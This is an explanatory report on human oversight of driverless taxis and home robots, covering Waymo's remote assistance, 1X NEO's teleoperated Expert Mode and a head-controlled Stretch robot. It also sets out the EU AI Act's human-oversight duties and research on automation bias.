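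Bad advice from remote assistants is a more serious worry. All seven companies said that their software would reject a dangerous suggestion. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Remote assistance largely avoids the problem of attention, because staff answer questions instead of watching an uneventful road. Its weakness is that the software must detect when the car needs help. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, but this never triggered a request for help, and an answer that took several seconds would have come too late. A driverless car must therefore handle emergencies alone, and remote staff can help only with problems that leave time to think.

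Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they lose contact with staff. That protects the passenger, but a stopped car can endanger others. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). California has since passed a law that sets where remote drivers may work and how they must be licensed, and requires companies to have technicians who can go to a car in trouble. Most of its rules take effect in July 2028.

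### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's own analysis of more than 271 million driverless miles found 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over comparable distances (Ibrahim, 2026, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published similar results in July 2026.

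| Who produced the figure | Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Waymo | Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Any crash reportable to the police | 68% fewer |

Waymo benefits from favorable safety figures, so the institute's figures matter more. They imply that human drivers had about five injury crashes for each one involving a Waymo over the same distance. The results cover the whole system, including the remote staff, but only in the places where Waymo has chosen to operate. They provide little evidence about snowy streets in Boston or other companies' cars. Still, anyone who wants to put a person back behind the wheel for safety now has to show that the person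 would prevent more crashes than the car already does.

### Boston

Waymo mapped Boston's streets in 2025 with human drivers at the wheel. That summer, councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out until the city had studied their effects on jobs, traffic and safety. According to Reason (2025), an advisory board including representatives of four labour organisations would then recommend whether to allow the cars. Even if the board recommended allowing them, every car would have to carry a "human safety operator".

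The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025) would impose the same condition on any autonomous vehicle that carries passengers or goods. The operator would have to be able to monitor the vehicle and drive it or shut it off. The Teamsters (2025), a union that represents many professional drivers, backed the bill and opposed a rival one that Waymo supported.

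At a packed hearing in October 2025, Waymo called the ordinance an "unprecedented ban". Donnelly, the National Federation of the Blind of Massachusetts and the state branch of Mothers Against Drunk Driving spoke in favour of driverless cars. A paramedic feared that the cars would block ambulances, and drivers feared for their livelihoods. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* quotes councillor Enrique Pepén, whose "main concern" was the loss of jobs. The councillors did not vote on the proposal after the hearing.

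In February 2026 Waymo asked the state of Massachusetts to legalise fully autonomous cars. The state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, called adopting them a "moral imperative" and compared them to a vaccine that could keep 80 percent of people out of the emergency room, according to Agency Checklists (2026). But that spring, after Paley had met union leaders, the governor dropped a provision that would have let driverless car companies operate in the state. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, summarises the Boston Globe's account of the decision and credits it to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers.

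A poll funded by a union coalition found that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters opposed driverless vehicles, MASSterList reports. But a survey by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that most voters supported wider access to them. Each result suits its sponsor, so neither is a reliable guide to what voters think.

Massachusetts still did not allow driverless cars when neighbouring Cambridge held its own hearing in October 2026. The city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, called them "a key to independence" for many people whose disabilities affect their ability to drive, according to Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026).

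### New York

Existing New York state law requires a licensed driver with at least one hand on the steering wheel (Newsmax, *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion*, 2026). New York City gave Waymo a permit to test eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn until the end of March 2026, with a safety driver in each.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run a limited number of driverless taxis outside New York City. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. A poll had just found self-driving cars deeply unpopular in the state. The Independent Drivers Guild had collected more than 20,000 signatures for a ban, and Open Plans, which campaigns for safer streets, argued that the cars did not suit the city. The New York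 Taxi Workers Alliance warned that job losses elsewhere in the state would also affect drivers in the city.

The Independent's *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City* reports that the Alliance had also helped to elect the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who said that policy should be "focused on the drivers". By June 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) had attributed Waymo's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions.

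The state's law on drivers is still an obstacle for Waymo, but the company has not given up. Waymo and Uber together spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson (2026), *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. Most of that money seems to have had little to do with driverless taxis, since an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million on a campaign to change car insurance. In September a new Waymo-backed group, whose members include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, began campaigning for driverless cars on grounds of road safety.

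### What a person in the car would be for

Other cities have had the same argument. In October 2026 the Minneapolis council voted 7–6 to require a licensed "human monitor" in the driver's seat, paid at least the minimum wage. The mayor vetoed the measure as a "backdoor way" of banning the technology, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports that the council failed to override him. Minneapolis would have been the first American city with such a rule. In November a bill to allow driverless taxis in Washington, D.C., failed in committee on a 3–3 vote. Its sponsor had already offered to cap the number of cars at 800 across the city and to give Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights.

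Many objections to driverless taxis would remain however much the cars improved. Drivers would lose more work to robotaxis that worked perfectly than to clumsy ones, and a better stop button would not change that. Their resistance is a reasonable response to a real threat, and crash statistics cannot address it. Better software or a technician nearby could, however, resolve concerns about blocked ambulances.

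The human monitor required by the Massachusetts bill would also do more for jobs than for safety. Some drivers would find work as monitors if the companies accepted the rule, and drivers would keep their present jobs if the companies stayed away, as Waymo's talk of a ban suggests they would. Monitors would do the same job Vasquez did, but with even less to do. The rule would need safeguards like those Uber added after the crash, such as checks on the monitor's attention, but the bill includes none.

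With a monitor in the front seat, blind passengers would again be riding with a stranger. The ride might still be safe and reliable, but Brunt would no longer have the car to himself. Blind people's organisations have therefore asked Congress to set national rules for fully autonomous cars in its next transport bill.

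## Home robots steered by people: 1X NEO and Stretch

Waymo's remote staff advise a car that drives itself, but employees of the robotics company 1X can directly steer NEO, its humanoid robot for household chores. Using a virtual-reality (VR) headset, an employee who is a stranger to the customer can move the robot around the customer's home. Hello Robot's Stretch, the one-armed robot on wheels in Yang and colleagues' scenarios, is also teleoperated, but its operator is the person who needs help. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, has driven one around his own home by moving his head.

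### How Expert Mode works

NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today*, promised that from the first day it would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. 1X intends NEO to work autonomously by default. For a chore the robot has not learned, the owner can book an employee whom the company calls an Expert. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, outlines the idea, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, fills in most of the details:

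1. The owner chooses a chore and a time for the session.
2. When the time comes, the owner lets the Expert in with a spoken command or a phone.
3. Lights around NEO's ears change colour for as long as the Expert is connected. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, they turn blue.
4. The Expert, who works in the United States, sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and controls its movements with VR equipment. 1X promises to blur any people in the picture, and the owner can mark rooms that NEO must not enter.
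5. The session becomes training data, so that NEO should need less help with similar work next time.

The owner can end a task at any time, but some limits apply from the start, whatever the owner wants. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, NEO's inventor Bernt Børnich explains that the robot will not handle hot, sharp or very heavy things. 1X has also initially blocked all cooking.

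1X writes that Experts "guide" or "supervise" the robot. An Expert who supervised it would be on the loop, but in press tests so far, an operator has controlled every movement.

### Price, deliveries and what NEO can do alone

NEO costs $20,000 to buy, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum. 1X announced that it had sold its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days, but customers had paid only a $200 deposit, 1% of the purchase price. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys a place on a waiting list with no promised delivery date, and customers can get it back until two weeks after 1X invites them to order. The orders are therefore good evidence that people are curious about NEO, but weaker evidence that they will have it in their homes.

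In April 2026, 1X began full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California (1X, 2026). The first robots went to its own laboratory and to staff who tried them at home. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and noted Børnich's promise to get robots into homes before the end of the year. At the start of December 2026, American customers were apparently still waiting, and 1X does not plan to deliver to other countries until 2027.

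The best-known independent test of NEO is by Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt, needed more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Fortune (2026) notes that it did none of these tasks autonomously. The test therefore showed how well a person could do chores by controlling NEO, but gave no evidence that NEO could do any alone. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich told interviewers operators would do most of the work at first.

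The software has improved since then. In January, 1X (2026) introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and converts it into movements. In the company's demonstrations, NEO ironed a shirt and opened a sliding door without having practised either. It still had trouble pouring and drawing, according to SMARTmania, and took 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement. In July, Vargas (2026) praised NEO's touch-sensitive hands but judged that it still lacked reliable autonomy. So NEO has been slow to arrive at least partly because it does not yet work well enough, whatever people think of the Expert.

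### The privacy objection

NEO can do more as soon as an Expert controls it. It is less certain that this makes the robot safer, since it nearly fell over while a person was in control. It also lets a stranger look around the owner's home from about adult eye level. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table. Blurring also does not affect the sound picked up by NEO's four microphones.

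This could matter more if 1X starts selling NEO as an assistive robot. The company is still working towards its long-term aim of helping older and disabled people, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Some people in the Orix Living survey liked the idea of a robot because they felt more reserved around human carers, and they would lose that benefit if an Expert were watching through the cameras.

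Børnich replies that early buyers enter a kind of social contract in which they supply data from their homes, which the company needs to improve the robot. He also treats privacy as a matter of degree, with owners who share more getting better help. Sharing is optional. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says it neither sells the data nor uses it to build profiles of owners.

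But opting out covers only the use of data to improve the robot. An Expert has to see a room to work in it, so an owner who doesn't want a stranger looking in must also give up Expert Mode and use the $20,000 robot only for basic chores.

Defenders of such robots also argue that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes. This is a fair answer to anyone who simply dislikes being seen, but it works less well for recordings, which a company may keep. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the effect is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Hackers, or police with a warrant, might also obtain material that the owner thought was private.

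SMARTmania describes a similar failure. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label objects in the photographs, shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both called the sharing a breach of contract. A light on the machine would not have warned anybody, because the leak came from people who handled the photographs afterwards.

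TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and only 48 were happy to let NEO train in their homes. These readers chose to answer, so their responses can't be generalized to the public, but many respondents in the Chiba University survey were also unwilling to share data with robotics companies.

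An owner can test some of 1X's safeguards at home, but only up to a point.

| Safeguard | What the owner can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each session | Whether a booked session waits for approval | That nobody can connect without it |
| Ear lights | Whether they change colour in a booked session | That they change for every connection, including a hacker's |
| Barred rooms | Whether NEO stays out | What happens to pictures taken through an open door |
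| Blurring | Very little, without seeing the Expert's picture | That it hides everyone and staff cannot turn it off |
| Opting out of training | Whether 1X accepts the request | That 1X then keeps the data out of its models |

A technically minded owner could use a home router to see when NEO sends a lot of data, though probably not what the data contains. NEO has a 5G connection that bypasses the router. 1X could move blurring into the middle column by showing owners the Expert's picture live on their phones, and an outside auditor could check much of the rest.

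Customers who pre-order NEO must accept 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which mainly covers the company's website and has no specific rules for what a robot's cameras and microphones record. The sales contract may be stricter, but buyers see it only when 1X invites them to order.

### Driving Stretch with the head

Henry Evans cannot speak or use his arms and legs because of a brainstem stroke. He can turn and nod his head, and he can move his left thumb just enough to click a computer mouse. In August 2023, when he was 62, a Carnegie Mellon-led team of engineers spent seven days at his home testing HAT (Head-Worn Assistive Teleoperation), a motion sensor that fits on a cap or other headwear (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Independence in the Home*). Sixteen able-bodied people and two with motor impairments had already tried the first version in two-hour trials (Padmanabha, Wang and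 colleagues, 2022, *HAT*).

Evans wore the sensor on an anti-snoring chin strap. He had suggested the strap because it would stay in place during spasms, and it also kept his glasses from slipping. A laptop converts the angle of his head into a speed for the robot. Stretch stays still while his head is within 10 degrees of its resting position. Beyond that, it moves faster the further he tilts or turns, up to 35 degrees.

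As with a joystick on a robotic arm, he can control only two movements at a time. In drive mode, nodding moves the robot forwards and backwards, and turning his head rotates it. In arm mode, the same gestures raise and extend the arm, and in wrist mode they work the gripper and turn the wrist. He changes modes with different patterns of clicks. In idle mode, the sensor's control is off, so he can look around without moving the robot.

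Evans's main task, which he repeated through the week, was to push a blanket below his knees, pick up a tissue, wipe his face and drop the tissue in a bin. He also scratched an itch, fed himself, put on lotion, and worked the lights and blinds. He played cards with his wife, using a card holder that the robot could turn like a wheel. He used the robot's cameras for tasks he couldn't see directly, and he didn't find this any harder.

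He completed all 17 set tasks, many of which were repeats, and did 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room. The times below are calculated from the savings that Padmanabha and colleagues report. They had already adjusted the times to exclude technical problems.

| Task | First attempt (minutes) | Last day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket, tissue and bin | 16.5 | 8.8 |
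| Scratching an itch | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Removing a soiled towel | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Feeding | 9.2 | 7.3 |

After a week's practice, Evans still needed more than five minutes to scratch an itch with the robot, which a caregiver could do in seconds. He was typically neutral about whether the tasks took a reasonable time. But when the researchers asked which tasks he would rather do with the robot than leave to a caregiver, he named scratching itches first. He said he would be "happy to have it stand next to me all day", ready to scratch an itch or hold a towel to his mouth.

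On a scale from 1 to 7, Evans rated mental demand at 6 and effort at 5 on the first two days, and both at 2 on the last. The ratings fell partly through practice and partly because the engineers simplified the clicks at his request. Mental demand rose again on the sixth day, when he chose his own tasks and tried to open a drawer and the fridge. Evans had taken part in many earlier robot studies, so someone new to robots would probably need longer to learn the controls. He was also the only participant, so the study shows what is possible for a person with good head control, not what most people with quadriplegia could manage.

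### Driver Assistance

Lining up a gripper with a distant object is hard for someone who cannot move closer to look. The engineers therefore added Driver Assistance, a form of shared control that the user switches on. The software searches the camera image for objects from a list of names, which the researchers typed in for this study. It treats the object nearest the gripper as the one the user wants, which is the cruder of the two methods that Dragan and Srinivasa compared.

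The assistance system gives each object a score of 1/(1 + 5d), where d is the distance from the gripper in metres. The difference between the two highest scores determines the weight of its help. If a can is 20 cm from the gripper and a cup is 60 cm away, the scores are 0.50 and 0.25, and the weight is 0.25. If both are equally far away, the weight is zero and the user steers alone.

This formula adds the software's command to the user's without reducing the user's share, unlike the usual blending formula. The engineers also let the software turn the base and raise or lower the arm to line up the gripper, but not drive forward, extend the arm or rotate the wrist. Evans still had to reach for the object himself, so if the software guessed wrong, it could point the arm at the wrong object but not move it there.

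On the fifth day he did three tasks with and without the software's help, varying which came first. Fetching a can of Red Bull from about three metres away took roughly 11 minutes without help and a little over 3 with it. Removing a towel took 8.5 minutes without help and 4.6 with it. Clearing away two cups was only a second faster with help, perhaps because the software helps less when two objects are close together. Without help, though, he knocked one cup over. His ratings of mental demand and effort were four points out of seven lower with help. He agreed or strongly agreed that he felt in control, and called the system "better than anything I have tried for grasping".

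People in several earlier experiments, including Javdani and colleagues' participants, felt less in control as the software did more. The limits on the joints may explain why Evans did not feel this way. He also had more to gain from assistance, because the can was hard for him to reach without it. But he tried each task only once each way and had helped to design the system, so the result needs repeating with other people.

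### When the signal fails

Evans normally stopped Stretch by returning his head to its resting position. This failed when the sensor drifted, probably from magnetic interference, because the software then treated his resting head as tilted. Drift was worst when his legs shook in the wheelchair and shook his head as well. He couldn't tell the sensor had drifted until the robot moved. Spasms could also make the robot move, as could glancing around the room if he had forgotten to switch to idle.

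Evans learned to click into idle mode and set the resting position again, and after the third day he needed no resets in the assigned tasks. But his clicker was plugged into the same laptop that read the sensor and sent commands to the robot over Wi-Fi, so it would not work if the laptop froze, unlike the separate stop button on the feeding robot ADA. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest that the system should ask the user to recalibrate when the sensor is unreliable, switch to idle after a sudden head movement, and slow the robot near the body. If the Wi-Fi failed, the safest response would be for Stretch to stop as soon as it no longer received commands. It would stay upright on its wheels, but Evans could not go and fetch it.

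NEO cannot just freeze when its connection drops, because it has to balance on two legs. An onboard computer runs its safety-critical functions, so it should be able to stay standing without an Expert. The launch statement by Jang and colleagues does not explain what the robot does with a half-finished chore. An owner who can walk over and take a plate out of its hands has little to worry about, but a robot that stops halfway through a job may be in a disabled owner's way until the connection returns.

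### Who gains control, and for how long

NEO's owner decides which chore to do and when, and the Expert makes nearly every decision while doing it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this leaves the owner with little sense of agency, which may hardly matter to someone who could fold their own shirts but prefers not to. Evans cannot scratch his own face, and driving Stretch lets him decide when to do it without asking anyone, though it takes effort. With NEO, the Expert does the work, but the owner pays money and gives up privacy and, unless they opt out, data. 1X also lets owners pilot NEO themselves, but the VR equipment probably requires working hands.

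1X wants the Expert's role to shrink, and labour costs are a strong reason. If an Expert earned $20 an hour, a month's rent would cover 25 hours of their time and leave nothing for the robot. A commentary in The Robot Report argues for the opposite plan, selling remote work as the product, with operators miles away cleaning homes or helping in eldercare facilities. Remote control by strangers would then be a lasting part of the service, and 1X would have to be open about when someone was in control.

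Evans also wants more automation. He told the researchers that HAT's biggest limitation was its lack of routines that the robot could carry out alone, and he proposed programming them on a screen and starting them with his head or voice. Such routines would spare him much of the steering and still let him decide when the robot acts. Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson (2025) accept in *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* that steering every movement is hard work. They have since looked for ways to let a robot respond to natural signals, as WAFFLE does at meals. The engineers behind the home study expect that Evans may prefer to keep steering when the robot wipes his face, moves his blanket or scratches an itch, because the right movement depends on what he feels at the time.

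## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The company 1X chose how customers approve a remote session with NEO, and the engineers who adapted Stretch for Henry Evans chose what would stop the robot. European law will soon limit such choices. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use such systems to appoint competent overseers. These duties take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They will probably exclude many feeding robots, because the Act's definition of high risk depends on older product laws that treat simple disability aids as low-risk.

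### What the maker must build in

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses it. If a care home buys a feeding robot, the manufacturer is the provider and the home is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design a high-risk system's controls and displays so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An example of such misuse is a care home leaving a resident alone with a feeding robot when the instructions forbid it.

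The oversight measures must suit the machine's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a limit on the fork's force and instruct the deployer to keep a trained carer at the table, much like the companion rule for the ReWalk exoskeleton. Instructions cost less than sensors, but Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so they cannot pass every risk to the carer.

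Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column suggests how a feeding robot could meet each requirement.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Features for a feeding robot |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice faults | Training on which foods the fork drops, and a warning when the camera loses the face |
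| Stay aware of automation bias | Practice meals with staged errors, so that carers see the robot fail |
| Interpret the output correctly | A screen that outlines the chosen piece of food and shows when the fork is about to move |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to pick a different bite or send the fork back, and food that a carer can serve by hand |
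| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that works when the main software freezes, and a planned way to clear the face |

The last paragraph requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and does not concern assistive robots.

The stop requirement is demanding because the system must halt in a "safe state". An arm that froze with the fork near someone's eyes would not meet that requirement, and one that pulled the fork back sharply could hurt a user who is biting it. The right response therefore depends on where the arm is when someone presses the button.

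The requirement on automation bias is much weaker. The provider must help overseers stay aware of it, but need not show that awareness helps them resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes an unsolved problem, the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias.

Article 14 also lets the provider choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A robot could comply by waiting for a nod before it brings the fork, or by bringing the fork unless the user objects. Methnani and colleagues describe a further option from the EU's expert group on AI, "human-in-command", in which people set the conditions for using a system and decide how to evaluate it. A resident who chose when the robot could offer food without being asked would have a small part of that control.

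### What the care home must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A care home with a high-risk feeding robot would have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the robot and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If staff had reason to think the robot presented a risk even when they used it as instructed, the home would have to stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities.

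A carer who recognises choking but needs a manager's permission to interrupt a meal lacks the "authority" the Article requires, and one who must also answer alarms in other rooms lacks the "support". But the Article leaves the home free to organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many robots one person may oversee. Japan's staffing rule for nursing homes, by contrast, fixes the number of staff but does not require that any of them be able to stop a machine.

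Families have no such duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces the clause that exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity. A husband who sets up a robot for his wife does not have to train as an overseer or keep logs, but if the robot is high-risk, its maker must still design it for oversight.

Neither Article requires the home to make the person eating an overseer. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, distinguishes a "deployer" under the AI Act from a "user" under medical device law, who can be any lay person who uses a device (MDCG, 2025). A resident could therefore be the robot's user while a carer held all the legal authority to oversee it. The home must inform affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. It must also inform people when a system helps make decisions about them, but only if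 the system is on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. A resident would see the robot approaching, and laws on consent still apply. But the Act does not settle whose reasons count, which was the main gap in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control.

### When a feeding robot counts as high-risk

AI in a physical product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and certain EU laws require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. The assessor is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

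The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two kinds of safety component. Some exist to prevent harm, such as a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks in. Others have a different purpose but become dangerous when they fail. The Commission's example is software that makes a gas boiler more efficient but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it went wrong.

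By this test, software that locates the user's mouth is a safety component, even if the maker advertises it as a convenience, because a mistake could send the fork into the user's eye. Software that guesses which food the user wants next is usually not a safety component, but it might become one if the user had a nut allergy and relied on it to recognise nuts.

Many feeding robots will probably fall outside the oversight duty because they will not require outside assessment. EU law treats a product intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device and puts each device in a class from I (the lowest risk) to III. MDCG's table shows that AI in an ordinary class I device is not high-risk, because the maker can certify the device without a notified body. AI in a device in class IIa or above can be high-risk. Wheelchairs and patient hoists are generally in class I, and a robot that only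 brings food to the mouth probably would be too.

If so, Article 14 would not apply to a robot that puts a fork into the mouth of someone who cannot turn away. Adding a feature that monitors swallowing and warns of choking might move the robot into class IIa and trigger the oversight duty. A small company could then avoid a good deal of work by leaving the safety feature out.

A maker cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human overseer. According to a summary of the draft guidelines on the legal news site Mondaq, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect its classification. High-risk systems must have human oversight.

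Some feeding robots may fall under the Act by another route. Annex III, the Act's own list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. That definition might cover CRAFTT, which looks for discomfort in the user's face, and WAFFLE, which predicts when someone will want the next bite, but it would not cover a robot with an ordinary joystick. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so lawyers could dispute whether unease at an approaching fork is an emotion.

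| Type of feeding robot | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Class I medical device | Probably not |
| Medical device in class IIa or above, with AI that affects safety | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Household robot with no medical purpose, whose safety depends on machine learning | Only through new machinery rules, due by August 2028 |
| Any robot that infers emotions or intentions from the face or body | Possibly, from December 2027 |

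### Machinery law and the personal-care standard

A company could also sell a feeding arm as a household gadget, without claiming that it helps disabled people. The arm would then come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. A medical feeding robot must also meet machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than the medical ones.

The Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning machines that learn. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, and the maker must make it possible to keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is about to do and why. For the feeding arm, these rules would mean a boundary around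 the plate and face that learning could not move, and a signal before each approach.

If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, the maker always needs an outside assessment. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that the maker trains once and then freezes, which is how most face-detection software works.

Mobile machines that work without a driver must, where relevant, let a supervisor receive information remotely. The supervisor can stop or start the machine or send it to a safe place, but only while they can see the area where it is working. This rule could affect a household robot such as NEO, but it would not affect an arm clamped to a table, because the arm does not travel.

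The AI Act was going to apply to machinery directly until the "digital omnibus" amendments, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

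Article 26 is not on that list. If the Commission carries over only what the omnibus requires, a care home that buys a household robot instead of a medical one will have no duty under the AI Act to give the people overseeing it training or authority, even if both robots have the same arm. Workplace safety law would still protect staff.

The international standard ISO 13482, published in 2014, gives engineers more detail. It covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants such as powered walking supports, and machines that carry people. Makers must first deal with hazards in the design, then add protective measures such as limits on speed and force, and only then rely on warnings. The standard lists hazards including wrong decisions by the robot, contact with moving parts, and people failing to notice the robot.

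ISO 13482, the standard written for robots that touch people, is voluntary and excludes medical devices. A class I feeding robot may therefore fall outside both this standard and Article 14, the two documents most concerned with a person's control over a care robot. Medical device law still requires the robot to be safe, and its maker can still borrow the standard's methods.

### The timetable in December 2026

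The omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where other product laws protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act's requirements can be limited |
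| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 begin to apply to uses on the Act's own list (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin to apply to AI in medical devices and most other regulated products (originally 2 August 2027), and the new machinery requirements must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Robots already on sale may never have to meet the high-risk rules. If a maker lawfully sells a single unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model indefinitely without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly and the robot is not intended for public authorities. This spares small companies from redesigning a working product, but it also gives them a reason not to improve it. For example, replacing a poor stop function in 2029 might bring the whole robot under the Act.

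Parliament and the Council gave late technical standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have been drafting such a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In the meantime, makers have to interpret "effectively overseen" largely for themselves, with help from national guides such as the Article 14 guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

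### Green's criticism

Ben Green doubts that rules like these work even when they are in force. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He also found that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on that person instead of on the agency or the company that built the algorithm.

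Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green was writing about decisions such as whom to release before trial, but his argument also applies to a feeding robot that cannot detect coughing. The maker could add a microphone and software that recognises a cough. Or it could write in the manual that a trained carer must watch every meal, which would make the robot look safer without changing the robot itself.

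### Whether overseers catch errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
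|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images with bad suggestions. These people had the competence and training that Article 26 requires, and the authority to disagree. That group had only five members, so its exact score is uncertain. In practice, bad suggestions would probably be rarer than 12 in 40, which might make overseers even less watchful.

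In a larger experiment by the European Commission's own research service, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the advice.

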